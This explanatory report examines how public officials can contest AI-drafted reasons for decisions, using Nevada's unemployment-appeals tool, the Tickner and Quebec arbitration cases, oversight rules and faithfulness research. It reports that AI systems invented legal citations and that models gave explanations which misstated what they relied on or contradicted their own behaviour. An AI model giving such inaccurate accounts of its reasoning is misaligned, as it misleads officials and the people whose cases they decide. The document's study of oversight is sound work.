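# Can Officials Contest and Revise Reasons Written by AI?

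## What AI-written reasons are and what officials must do with them

An AI-written reason is text generated by an AI system that states why a public body should make a particular decision. Agencies, tribunals and ministries use such text in decisions about benefits, asylum, grants and regulation. The systems are typically large language models, which write by predicting which words are likely to come next. The official is the person legally responsible for the decision, such as a caseworker, tribunal member, minister or rule-writer. An official adopts an AI-written reason by issuing it as their own.

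*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an official inventory of 3,611 uses of AI in the US federal government, 445 of them classed as high-impact. The total includes every kind of AI use, so it is only an upper limit on the number that produce reasons.

### Why public bodies give reasons

Some decisions need hardly any explanation. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2025) gives two examples: a traffic ticket backed by video of the car running a red light, and an online fishing licence application, which a computer may decide as long as the applicant can appeal to a person. He thinks such cases are rare, and that most administrative acts call for a rationale at the time the official takes them.

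The person affected by a decision needs reasons to object to it. A claimant who learns only that she has lost cannot tell whether to dispute the facts, the law or nothing at all. Courts need reasons too, because judges cannot redo the work of every agency. In the United States, the *State Farm* decision requires an agency to "articulate a satisfactory explanation" that connects the facts it found with the choice it made. Caputo describes the duties to keep records, give reasons and disclose information as devices that let generalist judges review specialists. He argues that outsiders must be able to understand the evidence, assumptions and trade-offs in a decision and identify who is responsible for it.

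Writing reasons also makes the decision-maker think. Pasquale reads the word "articulate" in *State Farm* as a hint that the law requires thought and not merely a supply of rationales.

When a person wrote the reasons for a decision, whoever received them could usually assume that somebody had thought it through. That assumption no longer holds when AI writes them. The claimant and the court still get a text, but the official may have only signed it. Judicial review does not reliably make up for this. Language models are best at producing plausible text, and Caputo, who believes that well-governed AI could make agencies easier to oversee, observes that courts which look into the substance of a decision often ask whether it is plausible rather than correct.

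Rubber-stamping means adopting a reason without examining whether it is right. The practice is older than computers, and Pasquale cites law professor Adam Samaha's view that it can be defensible when officials are overloaded and the decisions turn out well enough at a tolerable cost. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong when checking would have shown the error. An official who signs a sound draft without reading it has therefore rubber-stamped it but not overrelied on it.

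### Summary, recommendation and draft ruling

AI-written reasons reach officials in three forms, and each keeps something different out of the official's sight.

A summary condenses the file and leaves the conclusion to the official. Utah's unemployment insurance programme uses a tool of this kind, according to an announcement by its vendor, Novatio Solutions, *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026). The tool questions claimants in conversation, then gives adjudicators a structured summary, a timeline and legal pointers. The announcement contains no accuracy figures, so it isn't evidence that the tool works well. An official can check every sentence in a summary against the file, find them all true, and still miss a document that the summary leaves out. In Utah, the tool also affects what goes into the file, because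 it gathers the information. If it doesn't ask a question, the claimant's answer won't be there for the official to check.

In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister was legally required to consider representations about land that Aboriginal women held sacred, but he relied on a summary of them. Pasquale quotes Justice Kiefel's objection that a minister who does this considers "someone else's view" of the representations. Pasquale concedes that reading everything can be impractical, as in a later case where the submissions ran to more than 700 pages. He would require a minister only to engage personally with the arguments that could decide the matter.

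A recommendation with a rationale adds an outcome and an argument for it. The official now learns the proposed answer before weighing the evidence. The rationale leaves out the case for the other outcome, and with it any sense of how close the question was. A rationale for refusing a grant may be entirely accurate and still omit the two facts that a competent advocate for the applicant would have put first.

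An AI-written draft ruling comes ready to sign. It presents findings of fact, statements of law and the reasoning that connects them in the same official style, so a sentence the model inferred looks just like one it took from the transcript. The draft doesn't show the choices behind the text. Any text the official leaves unchanged also becomes an official finding, and readers outside the agency can't tell who wrote it.

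### The Nevada unemployment appeals

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) has the best-documented AI system for drafting rulings in American benefits administration. When the pandemic shut the state's hotels and casinos, weekly unemployment claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000, and the backlog of appeals against benefit decisions grew to more than 40,000. For each appeal, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from both sides and writes a decision.

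DETR began talking to Google in 2023. In June 2024, its IT administrator, Carl Stanfield, said in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* that a referee took three hours on average to review a hearing and write the ruling, while the AI system could issue one within five minutes. State officials approved the contract that August.

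Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the planned workflow a month later. The system would receive the hearing transcript and the documents in evidence. It would then search a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals and feed what it found to the language model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model would write a recommended decision to approve, deny or modify the claim, with its analysis. A referee would sign and issue the document if they agreed with it and revise it if they didn't, in which case DETR would investigate the discrepancy. A committee would meet weekly during development and quarterly after launch to look for bias and for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

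Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award submission, describes the tool as producing "summaries" and "recommendations" while referees keep full authority. DETR does not describe the tool as a drafter of rulings, but if a referee can sign the document and send it out, it is a draft ruling.

For a long time it was unclear whether the system was in use. In May 2025 Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* reported on it in the present tense. Stanfield told the outlet that the AI took two minutes and that the referee, who had attended the hearing, took another three to five to check for errors. The award submission claimed that turnaround had fallen by "up to 75%", but gave no number of cases or method. Yet in March 2026 The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the rollout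 was still weeks away because the system had been less accurate than hoped. DETR was testing the tool on old appeals. The tool had at times cited the wrong Nevada law and had failed to gather information from all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both faults had since been fixed, but that teaching the system to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

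The March 2026 account is more credible on this point because it is later and more specific, and its admissions come from the agency's own director. If it is right, the speed figures from 2025 probably describe tests or expectations. Gizmodo reports that the backlog had already fallen below 5,000 in September 2024, before any launch, so that decline can't be attributed to the tool.

The five-minute figure also looks too low. By March 2026 a DETR spokesperson put the human check at 10 to 30 minutes, on top of five minutes for the ruling, while an appeal without AI took from 10 minutes to several hours. By those estimates, AI makes long cases much shorter but may make simple ones longer. It is unclear how much checking a referee can do if managers hold to the original target.

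The contract required a 90 percent success rate, meaning that state workers judged nine in ten decisions correct. At that minimum, one draft in ten would still be wrong, and the referee would have to find out which. Because the test measured only whether the decision was correct, a draft that reached the right result for a wrong reason could also pass. If the referee signs a draft containing a false fact, the error may stand, because a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact, as an attorney at Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo.

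DETR has since begun using the tool to help with appeals, Lyle (2026) reported on 3 September 2026 in *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI*. State senator Dina Neal said that nobody had yet reviewed where the system failed or where people trusted it too readily. A legislative committee has backed an oversight bill for the session that opens in February 2027. Nevada's referees may override the system's recommendations, but there is no public evidence of how often they do so or how often they should.

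### An invented case

The following small example illustrates the referee's task. The example and its rule are invented and are not based on the law of Nevada or any other state.

A worker quits after her employer cuts her week from 38 hours to 22. A person who quits can still receive unemployment benefits if she had good cause, and a large cut in hours is good cause if she first raised it with her employer. The agency refuses her claim and she appeals. After the hearing, an AI system drafts a ruling that denies her benefits because she "never raised it", and cites an earlier appeal decision as precedent.

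The transcript of the hearing mentions an email to her manager. The precedent concerned a change in shift times, with no cut in hours.

Neither problem is visible in the draft, which is coherent. If she never raised the cut, she loses. The email does not prove that she should win, because it would satisfy the rule if it asked for her old hours back but not if it was about holiday dates. At this stage, the referee can know that the finding on which the whole denial depends lacks support, and that the cited precedent does not supply any.

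### Justifying a decision and explaining what caused it

Suppose the referee asks why the draft contains the words "never raised it". The referee may want to know what justifies the finding, including which evidence shows that she kept silent and why silence matters under the rule. Or the referee may want to know what caused the system to produce those words. For example, the model may have missed one line in a long transcript, or reproduced a phrase that appears in many past denials. Nobody can tell the cause from the draft. Pesch (2025) states in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* that these models are opaque and that it is not possible to trace elements of the output back to elements of the input with certainty.

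The reason that justifies a decision can differ from what caused it. A lucky guess may come with a reason that the evidence fully supports. A complete and accurate account of the cause may also fail to justify the decision. For example, the fact that the most similar past appeals ended in denial might explain the output, but it would justify nothing about this worker, whose email was in none of those appeals. The same is true of human decisions, since a referee in a foul mood can write sound reasons. The worker and the court are owed the justification, while DETR's engineers need the cause if they want to stop the error from recurring. Faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the output, is therefore separate from whether the reason is right.

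Judges and ministers have always signed text that their staff drafted, but Pasquale gives two reasons not to treat the system like a law clerk. First, he argues, a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, while a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Second, doctrines like the one in *Tickner* require the official's own mind to engage with the material, whoever wrote the memo. The first argument will mostly persuade people who already believe that prediction cannot amount to reasoning. The second is stronger because it holds however capable the model becomes.

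### The four abilities

Capacity to contest is an official's demonstrated ability to understand, test, revise and defend an AI-written reason in the conditions of the job. In the invented case the four abilities look like this:

- **Understand.** The referee can state what the draft decides, under which rule, and which fact carries the result. Here everything hangs on "never raised it".
- **Test.** She compares the draft with the evidence and the law. She finds the email in the transcript, asks what it said, and reads the precedent itself.
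- **Revise.** She can strike the finding, drop the precedent, take further evidence on the email if she needs it, and change the outcome if the evidence calls for that.
- **Defend.** She can explain the final decision to the worker, the employer or a court in her own words and answer objections, with the help of a decision record: the evidence, drafts, prompts, edits and reasons that the agency keeps so that others can review what happened.

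An official can understand, test or revise a reason without doing the other two. A referee who reads the draft closely and can repeat its argument accurately has understood it, but if she never opens the transcript, she will deny the claim on a false or unproven fact. Her colleague tests the reason by opening the transcript, and he spots the email. But he can't revise the reason, because his software only lets him approve it or send the case back to a queue. He has run out of time, so he approves it.

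Editing can also mislead a supervisor. Someone may shorten the draft, soften its tone and correct the worker's job title, but leave "never raised it" unchanged and untested. The record would still show a long list of changes.

Defence is the easiest ability to fake, because a referee can repeat the draft's reasons. A fluent referee can tell the worker that the rule requires her to speak up first, that she did not, and that precedent supports the denial, and sound convincing until the worker asks about her email. Less obviously, a referee may reach the right decision without being able to defend it. She may sense that the email matters, reverse the draft and award benefits. When the employer appeals and asks why one message to a manager counts as raising the cut in hours, the referee has no answer, and the correct decision may be overturned as a result.

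## When an official may adopt a reason they did not write

Courts generally allow officials to sign text their staff drafted, but the law limits this practice. Some statutes require a named person to consider certain material personally, and a broader rule bars anyone who holds a delegated power from delegating it further.

### The minister's duty to consider

The best-known statement of the personal duty is the Federal Court of Australia's *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). In July 1994 Robert Tickner, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, banned work on a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia for 25 years. The heritage statute allowed this only after he considered an expert's report and the public representations attached to it. The representations, about 400 in all, reached his Canberra office the day before he signed, while he was in or near Sydney. He saw only a few that his staff faxed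 to him. An adviser read some of the rest and assured him that the report reflected them adequately.

The court upheld an order quashing the ban because the public notice was defective and Tickner had not considered the representations. Chief Justice Black held that considering a document involves an "active intellectual process" directed at that document. Staff could sort the representations, group identical ones, summarise technical attachments and check that documents were authentic. He accepted that some representations might be suitable for summary, but the minister had to look at those that relied on photographs or layout himself. Justice Kiefel, whose objection to summaries appeared earlier, was stricter.

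Justice Burchett drew a more useful distinction. He held that a minister may have help in finding out what the documents contain, but may not rely on other people's assessment of what the arguments are worth. Suppose a farmer objects that a new road would cut her cattle off from water. On Burchett's approach, an AI system may tell the minister that she has made this objection, but the minister must decide whether it is a good one. Under this kind of statute, a recommendation with a rationale is therefore riskier than a summary, because it already includes an assessment of the arguments.

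The duty in *Tickner* came from the wording of one Act, which required the minister to consider the representations and barred him from delegating the task. Black treated this duty as an exception to the general rule that ministers need not do everything personally. In an earlier case, *Peko-Wallsend*, another judge allowed a minister to rely on a departmental summary as long as it brought every material fact to his attention. A grants officer or benefits referee has a duty as strict as Tickner's only if a statute imposes a similar one. Even under the *Peko-Wallsend* standard, an official may not rely on an AI-written summary that omits a material fact.

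The judges found out what Tickner had done from his diary, the time the documents arrived, and a briefing note that told him only that the submissions had to be "received and acknowledged". An official who works with AI and signs forty rulings in an afternoon leaves similar evidence. Tickner's lawyers argued that the matter had been urgent, but Black refused to accept urgency as a reason to weaken the duty.

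### The Quebec arbitrator

Under the rule *delegatus non potest delegare*, someone who holds delegated power cannot pass it on. According to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, courts in Canadian administrative law presume that a body with the power to make discretionary or adjudicative decisions must exercise that power itself. The presumption does not cover purely administrative tasks that involve no significant judgment. A statute can override it, expressly or by implication, but there must still be standards to guide whoever takes over the decision.

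The Quebec Superior Court applied the rule to AI in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an arbitral award because of AI-generated reasoning. The operator of a residential care home and the association representing it had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because they had missed the contract's 90-day deadline for giving notice of the dispute.

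Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that his analysis relied on three court cases, an article and an arbitral award that do not exist, plus an irrelevant labour tribunal decision. There was no direct proof that he had used AI, and the health body argued that the court needed an expert to conclude that he had. Justice Martin Sheehan disagreed and inferred AI use on the balance of probabilities, because the case numbers led to unrelated decisions.

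Quebec courts cannot review the merits of an arbitral award, so the award would have stood despite an honest legal mistake. The arbitrator's conclusion may not have been a mistake. The judge noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a comparable notice clause in a construction dispute, so the arbitrator could have cited real authority. The judge annulled the award anyway because the arbitrator the parties had chosen had handed over his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. An official who adopts a bad reason for a defensible outcome runs a similar risk.

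The judge gave several grounds for holding that arbitrators must write their own reasons. The parties choose an arbitrator for that person's skill and experience. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, and typing confidential material into an AI tool may breach that duty. Public confidence in arbitration also depends on the chosen person making the decision. The ground most relevant to officials is that writing reasons can change the writer's mind. The judge quoted the Court of Appeal's remark that people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong. A referee who receives a finished draft never makes that attempt, so she has to check the draft if she wants the same protection.

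The Quebec Superior Court judge wrote that awards containing some false citations, or drafted with some help from AI, would not all be treated the same way. Minimal use, or use on a minor point, might lead to a different result. He also left open whether a court hearing an appeal or an application for judicial review might uphold a reasonable decision despite such a lapse. This award failed because the invented authorities were the only ones supporting the arbitrator's own analysis, and closer checking might have changed the arbitrator's mind. A commentator on Mondaq reads the judgment more strictly, as clearly allowing machines to do research and clerical work but not to write reasons.

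The case also concerns an arbitrator, not a public official. Nobody chooses their benefits referee, so the argument from the parties' choice does not apply to officials, but the arguments about writing, confidence and delegation do. The health body had pointed to immigration cases in which applicants complained that officers used Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool for displaying case files. Canada's Federal Court had rejected those complaints because, as Justice Sheehan explained, the evidence showed that the officer had made the decision. The immigration department states that Chinook contains no AI and evaluates nothing, so these cases cannot settle what happens when a system writes the reasons. They do suggest that an agency would have to prove that a person made the decision.

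### Whether thinking can be delegated at all

Pasquale wants a wider rule than either case provides. He argues that thinking about a case is a duty the responsible official cannot pass to a machine, even if the machine's reasons are plausible. He says a legal opinion should come from real intellectual and emotional engagement with the people involved, and relies on Kiefel's requirement in *Tickner* that the minister appreciate who is making each argument. He thinks a model could receive long descriptions of the claimants and still only predict the words of someone who appreciated their situation. If there are too many cases for the responsible people to think about, he would appoint more such people or have parliament spread the duty among more officials.

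This goes too far as a description of existing law, and Pasquale partly presents it as a reform, urging courts to revive doctrines that require active consideration. One is the British and Australian rule against fettering discretion, which requires an official to remain open to the particulars of each case. A challenger could use it against an official who always follows the software. Pasquale acknowledges that American law has no such doctrine. His case is strongest where a decision requires judgment about a person, such as whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth. It is much weaker where the question is whether a form met a deadline, and he exempts decisions that are both simple and low-stakes.

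In the abstract of *Rubber Stamps* (2025), reprinted in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, Adam Samaha argues that the case against rubber-stamping in government is "surprisingly limited". The law largely permits the practice, and where it does demand thoughtfulness, the demand is modest and courts probably cannot enforce it. In his Jotwell review, Daniel Walters explains that the article's central distinction is between actual power, which means doing the work and deciding, and formal authority, which means signing off. Open delegation can move both to the same person, while rubber-stamping moves only the actual power.

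Samaha defends rubber stamps only in some cases. In Jotwell's account, they are on average worse than the alternatives, because a rote signature adds a step without improving the decision. Besides the overloaded offices already mentioned, Samaha's defence covers decisions of such low priority that the effort of examining each one closely would be better spent elsewhere.

Nevada's pandemic backlog looks like the overload he has in mind, but an agency can use his defence only if it knows how often the unexamined drafts are wrong. The defence also depends on whose priorities count. One unemployment appeal may be minor to an agency with thousands of files, but it may decide whether the worker can pay her rent.

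Extending the defence to AI raises another difficulty. When an official signs everything a system produces, the system is in effect making the decisions, and the public cannot tell. A legislature content with this could openly authorise automated decisions and attach safeguards. Rubber-stamping has the same effect without a legislative debate. Samaha himself warns, in an abstract reprinted by Notice & Comment, that cheap machines for writing reasons make rubber-stamping "easier to hide and harder to stop".

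Samaha is also pessimistic about remedies, because the most effective ones tend to cost the most. These include audits of how thoughtfully officials decide and requirements that they explain a decision live. Personal sign-offs and waiting periods are cheap but have limited effects, so an agency that responds to worries about AI by requiring a signature has picked one of the weaker options. Samaha recommends using the expensive measures selectively, which is compatible with much of what Pasquale wants. They disagree mainly about the many routine decisions that matter a great deal to one person.

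### How far the clerk comparison holds

People who defend AI-written reasons often argue that if a judge may sign what a clerk fresh out of school drafted, a referee should be allowed to sign what a model drafted.

The law has always limited how judges may use clerks. The Quebec Superior Court accepted that decision-makers may use researchers, clerks and translators, but only if the decision-maker remains responsible for the writing and nobody could conclude that a third party had taken control of it. The judge quoted guidelines from the Canadian Judicial Council, which represents the country's senior judges. They forbid judges to delegate decisions to a judicial assistant, an administrative assistant or a computer program, whatever its abilities. Tickner, too, lost because of how he used a human adviser. The comparison between AI and human assistants therefore holds for the official's duty,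 and it does not permit officials to sign unread drafts from either.

The comparison with a judge who signs a clerk's draft after a light read is weaker as a reason to trust an AI tool. The judge hired the clerk, has seen his earlier work and can ask which documents he read. He can lose his job. If he was unsure whether an email counted as notice, he will probably mention it. She may be wrong to trust him, but her trust has some basis in experience. An official using a new AI tool has no such basis unless somebody has measured how the tool performs on cases like hers.

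A clerk can also give evidence. In *Tickner*, the minister's adviser testified for about three days. Cross-examination showed that she had not read all the representations and that her account of what she had told the minister was vague. The Federal Court of Australia decided the case largely on that evidence. Nobody can cross-examine a language model in that way, because its account of why it wrote a sentence may not match how it actually produced the sentence.

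Clerks and models also make different mistakes. A clerk who cannot find a precedent will usually leave a gap or complain. A model may instead invent a case and cite it in the correct format, leaving no visible gap to warn the reader. The Quebec Superior Court noted that invented citations usually look genuine and can be detected only by careful examination. A light read that catches a tired clerk's errors may therefore miss a model's.

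Some staff already use AI to write drafts for officials. Pasquale cites reports that staff of two US federal judges used generative AI to draft orders, which misquoted state law and named people who did not appear in the case. A judge who signs a clerk's draft may be adopting a model's reasons without knowing it. The practice of signing staff drafts therefore provides less assurance than it once did, unless the office has a rule about which tools its staff may use and how they must check the output.

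### What oversight rules require of the overseer

Courts usually apply these limits after something has gone wrong. Legislators and regulators have also written rules in advance for people who oversee AI systems. Most of these rules describe the abilities an overseer should have, but few require anyone to demonstrate them.

The EU AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or examine asylum applications. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a test of whether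 the overseer can do the job. A vendor might also argue that these duties do not apply to a summarising tool, because the Act exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. Exceptions carry safeguards such as human intervention. An official's signature exempts a decision from the article only if the official played a real part in it. Under European regulators' guidelines, oversight should be more than a token gesture and should come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The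 Dutch data protection authority's guidance on meaningful human intervention covers staff, the design of the technology, the work process and governance. None of these texts requires the overseer to pass a test first.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement. Older AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. This gives an agency a strong reason to keep evidence of its reviews, but it can gather that evidence only after it has begun to decide real cases.

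In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to ensure that the people operating high-impact AI have adequate training and assessment. The assessment requirement goes further than the European texts, but each agency decides the content, so a short quiz on the user manual might qualify. The memorandum does not cover state bodies such as Nevada's DETR.

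Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers systems that recommend decisions as well as those that make them. It sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. At the upper two levels, a human must make the final decision and staff must complete training. At the highest level, the department must also have a way to verify that staff completed the training. This verification shows only attendance, so a caseworker who completed the training could still approve a ruling based on a precedent about a different issue.

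An agency could therefore complete the paperwork for any of these rules without finding out whether its officials would notice the email in the invented unemployment appeal. Mostly, the agency just declares that it has met the rules' conditions on competence.

### Sorting decisions before adopting reasons

No court or regulator has set a single scale for deciding which AI-written reasons an official may adopt and how much work the official must do first, but the sources above supply the parts of one. The statute comes first. If it names a person who must consider the material and does not let that person delegate, as in *Tickner*, the official must consider it personally, however trivial the case looks.

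Otherwise the answer depends on three features of the decision. Stakes are what the affected person could lose and how hard that loss would be to put right. An agency should measure them from that person's side, for the reason given about Samaha's low-priority cases. Discretion is the room for two careful officials to disagree on the same facts, and it also makes the delegation rule apply. Ease of checking depends on whether the official can compare the decisive facts and law with the original documents in the time the job allows. The combinations below are a practical proposal, not a statement of any country's law.

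| Stakes | Discretion | Checking | Example | What the official should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Little | Easy | Renewing a fishing licence | Adopt the reason, check a sample, and offer a quick appeal to a person |
| Low | Much | Easy | A small grant for a street festival | Read the application, use the draft as a starting point, and decide personally |
| High | Little | Easy | Refusing a benefit because income exceeds a fixed limit | Check the decisive figure and the rule in every case before adopting the reason |
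| High | Much | Easy | Whether a worker had good cause to quit | Read the core evidence, form a view on it, and then use the draft only where it matches |
| High | Much | Hard | An asylum claim that turns on credibility | Write the decisive findings personally and use AI only to organise or search the file |
| High | Little | Hard | A penalty that depends on a long technical calculation | Get an independent check of the calculation, or do not adopt the reason |

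How long checking takes also determines whether the tool saves time. If an official can confirm the decisive points in ten minutes and would have needed two hours to write the ruling, the draft is worth having. If confirming them means rereading the whole file, most of the saving disappears, and an agency that still claims it is relying on its officials not to check. Giving officials more time or adding staff would then be a better response than requiring another signature.

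One file can contain findings from several rows. In an unemployment appeal, the referee can check whether the claimant filed on time by comparing two dates, and then adopt the draft's answer. Deciding whether a large cut in hours gave the claimant good cause to quit takes judgment, but the referee can at least read the evidence. The hardest finding may be whether to believe the claimant about an unrecorded conversation with her manager, which no document can confirm. The referee heard both of them testify, so she should decide that finding herself, and write down why, before she opens the draft.

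## Understanding what an AI-written reason shows

To understand a draft ruling, a referee needs to know what kind of claim each sentence makes, which sentences the outcome depends on, and what the draft leaves out.

### Reading the draft line by line

An AI-written reason can contain four kinds of statement. A finding of fact is a claim about what happened, and the rule is the legal test. Application states whether the facts meet the test. Weighing gives some competing considerations more importance than others. The draft does not label these statements, so the referee has to separate them herself and then look for what is missing.

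The table does this for the invented appeal of the worker whose weekly hours fell from 38 to 22, and it includes the full draft.

| Line of the draft | Part | What the referee should notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The employer cut the claimant's week from 38 hours to 22. | Finding of fact | A single work schedule could confirm it |
| 2. She resigned because of the cut. | Finding of fact | This is a claim about her motive, and it helps her |
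| 3. A large cut in hours is good cause to resign if the worker first raised it with her employer. | Rule | It has two conditions: the cut was large, and she raised it first |
| 4. She never raised it. | Finding of fact mixed with application | "Never" is a claim about everything that happened before she quit |
| 5. An earlier appeal decision denied benefits to a worker who resigned without complaint. | Rule, through precedent | The draft gives no reason to think the two cases are alike |
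| 6. The hardship of the cut does not outweigh her failure to give the employer a chance to respond. | Weighing | The rule in line 3 does not call for any weighing |
| 7. She therefore left without good cause and cannot receive benefits. | Application | It needs only lines 3 and 4 |

Line 4 could mean either that the worker never contacted her employer about the cut, or that she did but her message was too vague to count as raising it. The first is a factual question that the referee can settle from the evidence, while the second is a legal question about what "raised" means. The referee needs to know which of these claims she is being asked to accept.

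Line 6 sounds judicious but adds nothing, because hardship doesn't affect the outcome. The worker wins if she raised a large cut and loses if she didn't, whether or not she proves hardship. The line could do harm if the referee took it seriously, because it would replace the agency's rule with a looser test. But in a decision about a festival grant, weighing considerations might be most of the reason. The official would ask which considerations the draft lists and why one of them prevailed.

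To find out which lines the outcome depends on, the referee can cross out one line at a time. The denial still follows without the precedent or the remark about hardship, but not without line 4, so she should spend her time on that line.

Omissions are harder to find because nothing on the page marks them. For each condition in the rule, the referee can ask what evidence would reverse the answer and whether the draft mentions any. Here, an email, a conversation or a witness could show that the worker raised the cut. The draft mentions none of these, even to reject them, so the referee knows to look for them in the transcript.

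The draft also contains no finding on whether the cut in the worker's hours was large. She lost 16 of her 38 weekly hours, or 42 percent. Denying benefits on the basis of line 4 doesn't require deciding whether that is enough, but if the referee strikes line 4, she will have to decide it herself.

### Testing whether the stated reason did any work

If the denial no longer follows once line 4 of the written reason is crossed out, then it logically depends on that line. The system may still have relied on something else to reach the denial. To test whether the reason is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the system relied on, someone has to change the case file and run the system again.

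Suppose a technician adds testimony that the worker emailed her manager to ask for her old hours back. If the new draft awards benefits, line 4 probably reflected something the system had used. If the new draft still denies benefits, but on a different ground, line 4 probably did not determine the result.

As controls, the technician would need to run the untouched file again, because a model can give different answers to the same input, and to run it with an irrelevant sentence of similar length added, because a model may react to any edit. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma can change an output, and that a model may ignore the file and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still label a text positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude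 that existing tests of this kind are unsuitable for models' explanations of their own answers. This is a serious objection, but good controls can meet part of it.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used both controls in tests of small, openly available models. The "candidates" were possible answers to factual questions, each with a short profile. Each model chose an answer, named a rival it had ruled out and stated what the rival's profile lacked. Rastogi then supplied the missing fact and asked again.

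In one example, a model rejected a film because its profile "does not mention the director's death". Rastogi added a false sentence, adapted from another film's profile, that gave a year of death. The model then switched to that film and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence instead, the model kept its original answer.

Across three models choosing among four options, only the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected rival in 25 cases, and only the irrelevant sentence did so in 7. The odds ratio was 3.57, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 8.26. Stated reasons therefore appear to have some connection to the models' choices. But the two sentences led to the same result in about nine in ten of the roughly 380 comparisons, so the effect rests on a small number of cases.

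Other results weaken the finding further. With three different models the counts were 10 and 6, which could easily be chance. Rastogi designed the study mainly to test whether the missing fact would also matter for an option the model had never mentioned, but among the original three models that effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The strongest result, which was unrelated to reasons, was that when the models had six options, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often in the rejected rival's profile than in an unmentioned option's profile. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

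The scoring was also prone to error. An early version of Rastogi's software recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1 percent of the responses that could be checked. Left uncorrected, this error would have produced six statistically significant findings instead of four. An agency that runs such tests on its own tool would also have to check the scoring.

Rastogi reports that in about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the model called a fact missing when the profile contained it. This figure matters to a referee whatever she believes about faithfulness. "She never raised it" is the same kind of error, and a reader can catch it with the file alone.

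The referee might ask the system why it wrote line 4. In a pilot on 40 questions, Rastogi's models named something a rival lacked in 20.8 percent of cases without prompting and in 72.5 percent when asked. Their accuracy stayed at about 68 percent, so asking produced more reasons without improving the answers. The reply may also not be a real report of why the system wrote the line because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues explain, a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate access to how that process went.

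### What explanations reveal about a system

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present more favourable evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Five models acted as observers and predicted the model's answer to a second question that differed from the original in one or two details. Each observer predicted once without the explanation and once with it, over 7,000 pairs of questions.

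The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 85 percent with it, they have gained 5 of a possible 20 points, so the score is 25 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. The observers' accuracy improved by 4 to 11 percentage points.

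This shows that explanations carry information, but it may not be about the system that wrote them. The researchers tested this by swapping in an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the score fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, and it fell even less for the other families. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation. On these figures, a referee should value an explanation mainly as an argument about the case and only slightly as evidence about the system.

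Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction, and the stronger models were mostly near the bottom of that range. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and hit the men. Anyone who had relied on the stated principle would have predicted that the car would continue straight and hit the women.

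Scores also varied with the subject, from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to nearly 43 percent on diabetes. Explanations may therefore be least informative about a system when a decision depends on values, though seven datasets are too few to establish that. All the questions used short, structured profiles, and the observers were models, so a caseworker reading a ten-page ruling might not gain as much.

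Some models write out step-by-step reasoning before they give a final answer, and an official may be able to read it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found that people did badly on a related task, identifying which steps in this reasoning depend on which. They took two models' reasoning on primary-school maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the one they had removed.

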